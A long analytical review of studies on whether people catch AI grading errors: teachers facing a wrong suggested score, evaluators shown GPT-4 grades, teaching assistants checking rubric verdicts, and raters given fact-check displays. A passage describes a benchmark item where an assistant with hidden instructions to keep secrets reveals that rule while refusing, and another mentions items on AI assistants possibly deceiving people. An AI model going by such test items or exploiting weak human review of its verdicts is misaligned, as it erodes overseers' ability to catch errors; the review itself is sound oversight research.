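The translation evaluators received error marks from the AI but gave the overall score themselves. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well 1,339 Greek schoolteachers corrected a wrong overall score they were given. The teachers averaged about 20 years' experience, and the researchers registered their plan in advance.

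### A wrong total beside a correct list

Each teacher saw one student's answer to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. A list labeled each of the answer's five parts correct or incorrect, and the answer already had a score of 5 out of 10. About half of the teachers saw an answer with four correct parts, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an answer with one correct part, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient.

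The researchers also varied at random whether the 5 supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI grader. No AI had actually produced it. Teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The main outcome is what the paper calls the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the suggested 5 unchanged is 3 points from the fair mark in either scenario. A teacher who raises it to 7 when the fair mark is 8 is 1 point away.

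| Suggested score of 5 | Label | Average gap | Share of the 3-point error removed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | Colleague | 1.38 | 54% |
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | AI | 1.58 | 47% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | Colleague | 1.93 | 36% |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | AI | 1.81 | 40% |

Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct parts and multiplying by two. The itemized grade in front of them had no errors and contradicted the total, but on average they removed only about a third to a half of the total's error. When four of the five parts were correct, a teacher could justify the suggested 5 only by making the remaining part worth half the marks.

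A correct list therefore doesn't ensure that people correct a wrong total shown beside it. Every teacher had a list, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. The teachers also had to enter only one overall mark, whereas teaching assistants in another experiment checked a verdict for each criterion.

The averages aren't enough to tell how many teachers caught the error. A gap of 1.58 could mean that 53% of teachers left the 5 alone and everyone else gave an 8, or that nearly everyone gave a 6 or a 7. Goulas and colleagues cite clusters of marks "at the benchmark grade" as evidence that teachers stuck to the suggested score, but elsewhere in the paper "benchmark" means the fair mark, and clusters there would be evidence that they corrected it. They have published the data, so someone could count how many teachers kept the 5. Nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate, because no teacher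 saw a correct suggested score.

### How much the AI label added

When the suggested score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. The difference in simple averages was 0.20 points, or about 14% of the colleague group's distance from the fair mark. The published figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, which gives a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50, or roughly 8% to 36%).

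When the score was too lenient, teachers corrected it slightly more if it was labeled as an AI's than if it was labeled as a colleague's, but the adjusted difference of −0.11 points was not statistically significant. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers corrected lenient mistakes "equally well" under both labels. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the AI label could have reduced corrections as much as it did with harsh scores, and the experiment might not have detected it.

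The contrast between harsh and lenient scores is also less certain than the main result. The two adjusted estimates differ by 0.41 points. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 0.28, and the difference would not be significant. But the paper reports a significant difference in a model that combines the two scenarios.

Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to the AI when it graded harshly because the harshness made it seem competent. After marking, teachers rated the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness and other qualities. The researchers attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100% because the two ratings overlap.

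This explanation is hard to reconcile with another of the paper's findings: teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both scenarios, though the gap was smaller when the score was harsh. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou described the mismatch as the study's most surprising result: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant." Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been partly justifying their choice.

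### Which teachers deferred most

According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology. The paper's subgroup figures instead measure how much larger the gap was under the AI label than under the colleague label.

For harsh scores, this difference was 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.49 among those with high technological literacy, and 0.53 among humanities teachers. The difference was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, those with lower technological literacy, and science and mathematics teachers.

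A group can show a large difference because it corrected the AI badly or because it corrected colleagues especially well, so these figures don't establish which teachers corrected the AI least. They are also weak evidence that the groups differ at all, since an effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance. The confidence intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution. Teachers rated their own technology literacy from −5 to 5, with a median of 4, so many of those with "low" literacy must have rated themselves fairly highly.

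### The pull of any suggested score

Teachers left a substantial gap even when they thought a colleague had assigned the score. Part of this may be anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. Measuring it requires knowing what scores the same or similar people would give without a suggested score, and the Greek experiment had no group that graded without one.

Teachers' grading habits could account for some of the gap. A teacher might give a weak answer a 3 or a 4 to avoid discouraging the student, whatever the suggested score. Some teachers said they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when grading. Such leniency could explain why the gaps were larger when the fair mark was 2. The comparison between the AI and colleague labels doesn't have this problem, because these habits should affect both groups equally.

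Researchers who study advice often measure its pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a teacher would have given an 8 but gives a 7 after seeing a suggested 5, the weight is (7 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8), or about 0.33. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found an average weight of about 0.3.

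If every Greek teacher would have given the fair mark unaided, and none went past it, the weights on the suggested score would be 0.46 for harsh scores from a colleague and 0.53 for harsh scores from an AI. For lenient scores, the weights would be 0.64 for a colleague and 0.60 for an AI. These are well above the usual 0.3, which suggests either that anchoring was unusually strong or that many teachers would not have given the fair mark even without a suggestion. Either way, the AI label accounts for only a small part of the gap.

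Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images on their own, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when the experts had limited time. The experts were more accurate overall with the AI, but the researchers estimated that wrong AI figures overturned correct first estimates at a rate of about 7%. Some of those reversals might have happened without the AI, since people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next, and everyone had the AI's help in the second round, so there was no unaided group for comparison.

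Moving toward a suggested number is often sensible. If two estimates are independent and equally good, their average is usually closer to the truth than either one, so a weight of 0.5 can be the best choice. The Greek teachers didn't have this reason to compromise, because they could find the answer in the list.

When the AI suggests a category instead of a number, people can't choose a value between its answer and their own. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring with the help of an AI. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%. Those rates include mistakes they would have made without the AI.

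### Grading first, then seeing GPT-4's score

Asking reviewers to record their own grade before seeing the AI's might weaken this pull. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, used this order in a real recruitment round. A nonprofit in Ghana was hiring graduates to teach in rural schools, and each applicant wrote six short essays. Evaluators graded every essay from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and applicants who scored at least 18 in total went on to a day of interviews and exercises.

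The researchers randomly assigned 697 applications to three procedures. In the first, the evaluator's grades decided who advanced. In the second, the evaluator graded an essay, saw GPT-4's grade for it, and then had to enter a final grade. In the third, GPT-4's grades alone decided who advanced. Evaluators in the second procedure could not accept the AI's grade by doing nothing, as they could have with a pre-filled form.

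GPT-4's grade was higher than the evaluator's first grade for 56% of essays, the same for 36% and lower for 8%. When the two differed, evaluators changed their grade only 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point, and their final grade still differed from GPT-4's in 80.6% of those cases. On average they moved roughly a fifth of the way toward GPT-4's grade (calculated from how often and how much they changed their grades), which is less than the usual weight of 0.3.

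They followed GPT-4 much more often when its grade was lower than theirs, revising 62% of the time, compared with 23% when it was higher. This resembles the Greek teachers' deference to a harsh AI, but it may have a simpler explanation. The rubric listed things an essay had to contain, so a lower grade from GPT-4 may have pointed to a missing element that the evaluator could easily confirm. GPT-4 also rarely graded below the evaluator, so its lower grades may have been better justified than its higher ones.

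The low weight can't be attributed to the order of grading, because no evaluators saw GPT-4's grade first. Recruiters can also rely heavily on AI. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters given a higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those given a lower-quality one, because they put in less effort and tended to select whichever candidate the AI recommended.

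An evaluator's first grade isn't fully independent if they know that help is coming. The evaluators in Ghana learned at the start of each application whether they would see GPT-4's grades. When they expected to see them, they spent about 10% less time on an essay before entering their first grade. But the second look took longer than the time saved, so the average time per essay was 193 seconds with GPT-4's help and 170 without it. The increase came mainly from essays on which the evaluator's first grade differed from GPT-4's.

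Committing to an answer may also make people defend it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's prediction. In the 206 cases where their answer differed from the prediction, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the person and the AI were right. Grading first would therefore protect a confident reviewer from bad advice, but it could also make a reviewer who is confident but mistaken harder to correct. The sample is small, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

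### Did GPT-4's advice improve hiring?

The essays had no known correct grades, so Awuah and colleagues looked at what happened to the applicants later. Different evaluators ran the interview day without knowing which procedure each applicant had gone through.

| | Evaluators alone | Evaluators shown GPT-4's grade | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Reached the cutoff for interview | 59% | 66% | 93% |
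| Received an offer | 21% | 25% | 39% |
| Accepted an offer | 15% | 16% | 26% |
| Correlation between essay and interview-day results | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Showing evaluators GPT-4's grades did not significantly increase offers or hires. The adjusted estimate for offers is a gain of 4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −2.5 to 12.3, so the grades could have increased offers noticeably or reduced them slightly. GPT-4 alone produced significantly more offers and hires than evaluators did with or without its grades.

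Much of GPT-4's advantage could come from inviting nearly every applicant to the interview day, which decided who got an offer. Inviting more applicants gave more good ones a chance but required more interviews. Awuah and colleagues therefore also compared only the top 50 applicants from each procedure, ranked by essay grade. About 32% of those graded by evaluators alone received an offer, compared with about 49% of those graded by GPT-4 alone.

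The correlations also favor GPT-4, but they cover only the 247 applicants who attended the interview day. When the researchers used both sets of essay grades to predict the interview day's results, the difference between the two sets was not significant. GPT-4's grades were probably more informative than the evaluators' first grades, though the evidence is only suggestive. If so, evaluators often rejected advice that would have improved their own grades.

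Evaluators who reject an AI's score haven't necessarily caught an error. Two evaluators who graded the same essays independently agreed only 44% of the time, so a change from 3 to 4 may just replace one defensible grade with another. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* describes a procedure that addresses this by keeping the original mark unless the second differs by more than a set tolerance, such as three marks. In the same research, examiners also re-marked scripts without seeing the original marks, a comparison the Greek experiment lacks.

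Evaluators in Ghana may also have rejected some of GPT-4's grades to penalize AI use, though the rubric included no such penalty. Detection software classified about 45% of the essays as AI-written. Evaluators overrode GPT-4 more often on these essays than on the others, and the difference grew as they gained experience.

For half of the applications in the second procedure, evaluators also saw GPT-4's reasons for its grade, including why it had not chosen the next grade up or down. Evaluators followed the grade more often when they saw the reasons, but only on essays that the software classified as written by people. Since nobody knew which of GPT-4's grades were wrong, this can't show whether the reasons helped evaluators tell good grades from bad ones or just made the grades more persuasive.

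### A trial of bare grades and explained grades

A trial that the Greek team registered in September 2025 could separate those two effects. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 schoolteachers grade several short pieces of student work under one of three conditions:

- no AI input
- a suggested grade from an AI
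- the same suggested grade with brief context about the task or rubric and a one-sentence reason

The first condition would supply the missing baseline, so the researchers could measure how far a suggested grade moves teachers from the marks they would otherwise give. They also planned to make only some of the suggested grades correct, to check whether an explanation makes teachers reject more of the wrong ones.

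Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but no results have appeared. Even a clear result would only partly answer the question about itemized and holistic grades, because one sentence of explanation gives a teacher much less to check than a verdict on every criterion. The trial also adds the context and the reason together, so it can't separate their effects.

A second registered trial, *Teacher Biases and AI* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali, 2026), uses real handwritten work. The plan was to divide 3,000 teachers equally among no AI, an ordinary chatbot and a specially trained assistant that gives either fair or harsh guidance. Comparing harsh guidance with no AI would show how far a harsh AI lowers marks, which the first Greek experiment could not measure. The plan includes no lenient assistant, so the trial won't show whether teachers resist generous advice more than harsh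 advice. It was due to finish in July 2026 and has no published results yet either.

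## Teaching assistants checking a verdict for each rubric criterion

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the software FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The trial ran from January to April 2025 with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. The assistants worked with an AI verdict on each of 35 criteria per essay, whereas the Greek teachers corrected one overall score.

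Students wrote two essays, each with a first draft and a revised one. The researchers randomly chose which assistants would have help from GPT-4o on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. Assistants without AI help used a nearly identical screen with the same criteria and a stock of past comments.

### Highlight, verdict, draft comment

One criterion required students to identify almond milk and oat milk as "substitutes in consumption", meaning that people buy one instead of the other. For each criterion, the software went through three steps:

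1. It highlighted the sentences in which the student seemed to address the criterion. Assistants could move the highlight.
2. It judged the criterion met or missing and showed the verdict as a colored checkbox. Assistants could flip the verdict with a click.
3. It drafted a comment, which was praise for a met criterion and usually a guiding question for a missing one. A comment from earlier semesters appeared beside it as an alternative.

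The box for the final comment started empty to discourage over-reliance on the AI, so teaching assistants had to insert a suggestion or write their own comment. The verdict had no similar safeguard. Its checkbox was already filled in with the AI's answer, so a verdict that a teaching assistant never looked at would apparently count as kept.

*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a stricter order, in which assistants finish grading before they see any AI comments. That keeps the comments from influencing the grade, but they also can't help the assistant notice a flaw in time to grade it.

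### Changed verdicts and caught errors

Assistants kept 88.7% of the AI's verdicts and changed 11.3%, or 2,747 out of 24,270. Michigan Engineering's announcement, *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them*, gives the figures as 88% and 12% and says that assistants "agreed with" the verdicts they kept, though they may not have checked them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a record of a person accepting something doesn't establish that it was correct.

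The 11.3% is the share of all verdicts that assistants changed, including any correct ones they changed by mistake, so it is not a detection rate. Calculating the share of wrong verdicts they caught would require an independent count of the wrong verdicts.

Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 60 randomly chosen essays on all 35 criteria, which took more than 13 hours. GPT-4o matched the expert on 84.6% of these 2,100 verdicts, so it was wrong on 15.4% if the expert was always right. But they did this to test how well GPT-4o scored essays, and they don't report which of its wrong verdicts the teaching assistants had changed.

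If the expert's sample is typical, about 154 of every 1,000 verdicts would be wrong. Assistants would change 113 verdicts, so they could catch at most 113 of those errors, and fewer if some of their changes were wrong.

| Share of changes that were right | Detection rate for grading errors | False-alarm rate | Wrong verdicts left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 0% | 41 |
| Three quarters | 55% | 3% | 98 |
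| Half | 37% | 7% | 154 |

Even in the best case, teaching assistants missed more than a quarter of the errors. If only half of their changes were right, their review didn't change the number of wrong verdicts.

The maximum share of errors that assistants caught may be even lower. Lu and colleagues also report an average of 2.83 flipped verdicts per essay, or about 1,990 flips across 703 essays, not 2,747. They don't explain the difference. If the smaller number is right, assistants changed about 8% of verdicts and caught at most 53% of the errors.

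Assistants reversed far more verdicts on the first essay (4.6 per essay, or about 13%) than on the second (0.7, or about 2%). Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to clearer criteria, which made the AI more accurate. That is plausible, but a different group of assistants used the AI for the second essay, and that group may have checked less carefully.

The expert's check makes it unlikely that assistants caught errors well on both essays. It covered 30 drafts from each assignment, so the AI's error rates on the two essays must average 15.4%. If the AI was wrong on only 2% of the criteria for the second essay, it was wrong on about 29% for the first, where assistants changed 13% of its verdicts. If it was wrong on 10% for the second, assistants caught at most about a fifth of its errors there.

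A falling override rate can therefore mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers have become less attentive. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and planting errors to see how many of them reviewers catch. The Michigan trial had no planted errors.

### Why assistants changed a verdict

In interviews, assistants said they made their own judgment first and treated the AI's as a second opinion. When the two differed, they read the highlighted passage and the text around it, and sometimes found that they had overlooked a student's mistake. They corrected verdicts because they used the verdicts to assign scores. They moved a highlight only 11 times during the trial, since its position didn't affect what the student received.

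The teaching assistants found the AI too strict but preferred that to leniency. They can refute a wrong claim that something is missing by pointing to the passage. But when the AI wrongly says that a criterion is met, one assistant explained, "I might skip over something."

That difference could also have made GPT-4o seem strict, because assistants would notice the strict errors and overlook many of the lenient ones. In the expert's check, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84.6% and its recall was 85.6%. Figures this close suggest that it accepted missing elements at about the same rate as it rejected ones that were present.

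The AI is often too lenient on the milk criterion, for example. It marks the criterion as met when a student writes only that the two milks are "substitutes", but instructors insist on "substitutes in consumption". The highlighted sentence looks right, so a teaching assistant will object only if they remember that "in consumption" is required.

Lu and colleagues suggest making the AI stricter when there is a choice, because teaching assistants find it easier to correct errors where the AI was too strict. But students would then lose marks they had earned if an assistant was careless.

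### Grading time and student revisions

Assistants took about as long with the AI as without it, though the paper doesn't give minutes per essay. On first drafts of the first essay, they gave an average of 10.5 comments with the AI and 6.6 without it. On first drafts of the second, the averages were 15.1 and 7.5. Some assistants said the AI made them faster, but the software's logs don't support this. Checking suggestions one by one and editing comments took up much of the time. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) reports that an earlier tool for programming courses, in which assistants also accept or override AI ratings, cut grading time by 24%.

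The trial's main result was that students' revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher when the teaching assistant had AI help, equivalent to meeting about two more criteria. Scores on a later test of the same material did not differ significantly.

We can't infer much about the accuracy of grading from this gain, because more comments could improve a revision even if the assistant never corrected a verdict. Lu and colleagues also scored the drafts with the same AI procedure that had produced the suggestions, partly because the assistants' own scores varied so much. A student who followed a comment based on a wrong verdict could then gain points because the scorer made the same mistake. The expert's check generally supports the scorer, but the paper doesn't report the scorer's accuracy separately for students with and without AI-assisted feedback.

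### How often single verdicts are wrong

Newer models were barely better than GPT-4o at grading the economics essays. GPT-5 matched the expert on 85.8% of criteria and Gemini 3 Pro on 85.7%. Much of the remaining disagreement may come from the wording of the criteria or the expert's reading of them.

Error rates on other material vary widely. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave five AI judges the same yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and for chatbot replies about health. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* covers 2,458 criteria for AI-written research reports and for records of AI coding sessions. Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, used yes-or-no questions to grade engineering mathematics.

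| Material | AI verdicts wrong | Who set the correct verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics essays | 15.4% | One expert | Lu and colleagues |
| Chemistry answers | 19% to 24% | A teaching assistant | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Health replies | 20% to 30% | Majority of human raters | Rao and Callison-Burch |
| Research reports | 5.3% (best model) | Two groups, disagreements rechecked | *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* |
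| Coding sessions | 10.6% (best model) | Two groups, disagreements rechecked | *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* |
| Engineering mathematics | 7.5% | Two researchers, after discussion | Chen and colleagues |

The error rates for research reports and coding sessions are averages of the rates on met and unmet criteria. By this measure, people working independently were wrong 5.5% of the time on research reports and 9.5% of the time on coding sessions, about the same as the best models.

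Errors concentrate on criteria where the models disagree. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that when four models agreed on a verdict, it was right 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time. A reviewer with 35 verdicts to check could start with the disputed ones. Checking only those would miss unanimous errors, and models do share errors. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the errors that one judge was most confident about, on criteria with rating scales, three other models repeated 96% of them, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

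In two recurring errors, a model may accept partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion or add a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain. Reviewers found similar problems when they checked 3,851 AI evaluations of handwritten calculus answers for *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026). They judged 10.67% incorrect, though each evaluation covered a whole answer rather than a single criterion. Besides misreading handwriting, the AI was too lenient with explanations that followed the expected steps but used faulty reasoning, and too harsh on valid methods that the rubric didn't list.

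Some models grade more harshly than people, and others more leniently. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), GPT-6 Sol marked 56 student projects an average of 48 points out of 100 below the teaching assistants, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 6 points below. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave handwritten university exams an average of 0.68 marks more than the human grader did. An assistant reviewing GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would probably override many of them. Some of those changes would correct overly harsh grading and others might excuse real flaws, but the override rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

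### Disputed verdicts that the AI got right

The engineering study helps separate AI errors from human ones. Chen and colleagues took a rubric that used levels such as "developing" and "accomplished" and replaced it with 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof correctly establishes a certain property. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, answered them for 50 submissions and gave a short reason each time. Two of the researchers, who also taught the course, answered the same questions without AI, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

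The AI matched the consensus on 92.5% of verdicts, compared with 93.8% for the more experienced researcher's initial answers and 86.8% for the newer teacher's. This comparison favors the two people because they wrote the consensus. Even on yes-or-no questions, they gave the same answer only 83% of the time, and one gave a student's proof 1 mark out of 5 while the other gave it 4.

With ten submissions for each question, there were 710 verdicts, so the AI differed from the consensus on about 53 of them. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

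| Reason for the disagreement | Verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different interpretation of the answer or question | 26 | 49.1% |
| AI overlooked or misread something | 12 | 22.7% |
| Student used a valid method the questions didn't anticipate | 7 | 13.2% |
| AI rejected an equivalent form of the right answer | 4 | 7.5% |
| The researchers were wrong | 4 | 7.5% |

In the last four cases, the researchers rechecked and found that the AI was right and that they had missed something even after their discussion. If they had been reviewing the AI's grades, they might have overridden these four correct verdicts, and the log would have shown the overrides as caught errors. They rechecked only the disagreements, so any errors they shared with the AI remain undiscovered.

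The largest group consists of judgment calls. In one, a student described a repeating signal as x(t) = x(t − T), where textbooks usually write x(t) = x(t + T). Both equations mean that the signal repeats after time T. The AI marked the student's version as a notation error, but the researcher didn't penalize it.

Other errors are easy to refute for someone who knows the notation. One question asked whether a student had correctly calculated a coefficient as −j/4, where j is the engineer's symbol for the square root of −1. The student had written 0.25∠−90°, which gives the same number as a size and an angle:

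0.25 × (cos(−90°) + j sin(−90°)) = 0.25 × (0 − j) = −j/4

The AI acknowledged that the two forms were equivalent but still answered "No". A reviewer who reads the AI's reason will notice the contradiction, but one who sees only the "No" has to convert one form to the other.

### Overturning a plausible verdict

Some wrong verdicts come with a true reason. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* gives a condensed example. A user fixing a software problem asks an AI assistant to open a settings file and paste a secret payment key from it. The assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal such secrets or mention this rule. It refuses, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets.

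The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions to the user. The AI grader gives the verdict "yes" because the assistant refused to reveal secrets. The assistant was right to refuse, but the criterion is about the instructions, not the key. The assistant broke the rule by mentioning it, so the correct verdict is "no".

To overturn the verdict, a reviewer has to reread the criterion, read the hidden instructions and find the sentence where the assistant reveals them. A reviewer who only checks the grader's reason against the conversation would confirm the wrong verdict, because the assistant did refuse. Highlighting the refusal would help, since the revealing sentence is in the same message.

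Confirming a correct "yes" takes more work than proving a "no", because the checker must read everything the assistant told the user, whereas one revealing sentence is enough for a "no". The coding records in this collection average 49,400 tokens. Labeling its 2,458 criteria took about 500 hours of skilled work, or roughly 12 minutes per criterion, compared with a little over 20 seconds for the expert in the economics trial.

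Whether a short answer is correct can depend on other parts of the student's work. Hajizada and colleagues describe a data analysis assignment in which students choose one piece of information to leave out of a model that predicts house prices, retrain the model, and interpret the change. The same interpretation can be right for one student and wrong for another, depending on what each left out and the results they got. A reviewer who reads only the passage highlighted for the last question can't tell whether the interpretation is right.

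## Raters shown whole answers, reasons or pre-filled subtasks

The Michigan trial logged which verdicts teaching assistants changed, but nobody compared those changes with a list of wrong verdicts. In other experiments, raters see some of the AI's work and then give their own answer to a question whose correct answer is known. Researchers can then separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. On yes-or-no questions, this split gives both the detection rate for grading errors and the false-alarm rate.

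### Ten versions of one fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked raters whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, had already checked each sentence. It split the sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted passages verbatim, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on every claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

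The output always had the same parts, so the team could show or hide them. It tested nine displays:

- search results alone
- search results with the selected quotes
- the overall verdict, with or without the confidence score
- quotes with claim-by-claim reasoning, with or without the verdicts and the confidence score
- two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not

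A tenth group worked without help. Each group had about 72 people, hired through the online platform Prolific, and nobody was in more than one. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while unaided raters were right 67.3% of the time. (On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI did better than people, with 87.7% against 75.1% in an earlier round.)

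| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | about 46% (calculated) |

The paper's text doesn't give the last two figures in the right-hand column. The 45% follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%, and the 46% is a rough conversion of a regression coefficient.

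Raters shown the reasoning and verdicts caught fewer than half of the AI's errors, which is worse than chance. The display carried a warning that it could be misleading, and each verdict was labeled as possibly incorrect. The tutorial had also included an instruction to be critical.

Only quotes without conclusions helped raters when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. Quotes raised raters' sensitivity, as measured in signal detection theory, from about 0.85 to 1.18, while showing reasoning and verdicts raised it only to about 0.95 and mostly made raters less willing to object (calculated from the table).

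The paper's sample output suggests why. It includes the claim that strawberries provide a significant part of the daily requirement of vitamin C. The AI reasons that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 g of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. But one of the selected quotes gives a range of 5 to 50 mg for fresh strawberries, and the reasoning doesn't mention the conflict. A rater who sees the reasoning can accept it without comparing the numbers, which a rater with only the quotes would have to do.

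The success of quotes may have a less flattering explanation. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, but the AI can find good quotes and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. On those sentences, raters who saw only the quotes got good information without the AI's mistake, so they were not resisting bad advice.

### A bare verdict and a verdict with its parts

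This experiment comes closest to comparing a holistic AI grade with an itemized one. Some raters saw only the overall verdict, while others also saw each claim with a reason and a verdict. Unlike the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues, it included many wrong verdicts.

The paper's coefficients imply that when the AI was right, raters who saw only its verdict were at least about 78% accurate, compared with 86% for those who also saw the parts. When the AI was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict were at least about 53% accurate, compared with 45%. Adding the parts therefore made raters follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

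The itemized display kept the overall verdict and added quotes and reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a plain checklist of verdicts. The raters also had to give one answer for the whole sentence, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people correct individual items.

Jain and colleagues report over-reliance for the two displays in the last rows of the table and for the overall verdict with a confidence score. They don't report it for the bare verdict or for reasoning without verdicts, where the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. But the coefficient for the verdict with confidence (−0.356) was close to the coefficient for one of those two displays (−0.343), so this is only weak evidence that a confidence score makes a verdict more persuasive.

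### Opposing arguments

Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw two opposing outputs did about as well as unaided raters. Reasoning and verdicts from one side misled people, but the same material did no measurable harm when a second output contradicted it. A rater can't defer to an AI that recommends both answers, so they have to choose on some other basis.

Where the AI was right, the opposing arguments didn't help raters. Overall accuracy with them was 64.9%, slightly but not significantly below that of unaided raters. This is what one would expect if raters ignored the arguments, and they had reason to, since the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one. Jain and colleagues also point out that they had not trained the model to argue for both sides, so a model that argues better might help more. The result shows that opposing arguments can keep a single verdict from swaying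 people, but not that they help people decide which argument is right.

### Money and practice

If raters over-rely on the AI because they make too little effort, paying them for accuracy should help. The team offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% right. On sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 67.1% of the time with the bonus and 61.4% without it. Raters who had the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right on only about 40% of those sentences (converted from the regression).

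Practice had a larger effect. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer produced a significant gain on the hard sentences, and the complete output with confidence lowered accuracy there from 74.1% to 70.0%. A display that helps beginners may stop helping them, or even lower their accuracy, once they have had practice.

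Jain and colleagues had also proposed a division of labor in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. This reached 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% when raters saw the quotes, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Some of the improvement with quotes may be due to practice, because the 91.3% comes from a follow-up open to everyone who had taken part before.

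### Two candidate answers to hard questions

If a single answer is too persuasive, showing raters two might make them think. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave raters the two most likely answers from GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, each with a short explanation. The questions came from eight sources and included graduate-level science, reading comprehension, fact-finding and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The results cover 122 items on which the model was unsure, and it got 46 of them right.

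Seeing the two candidates raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the AI's preferred answer was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from raters adopting correct answers, although the AI was right on well under half of the items.

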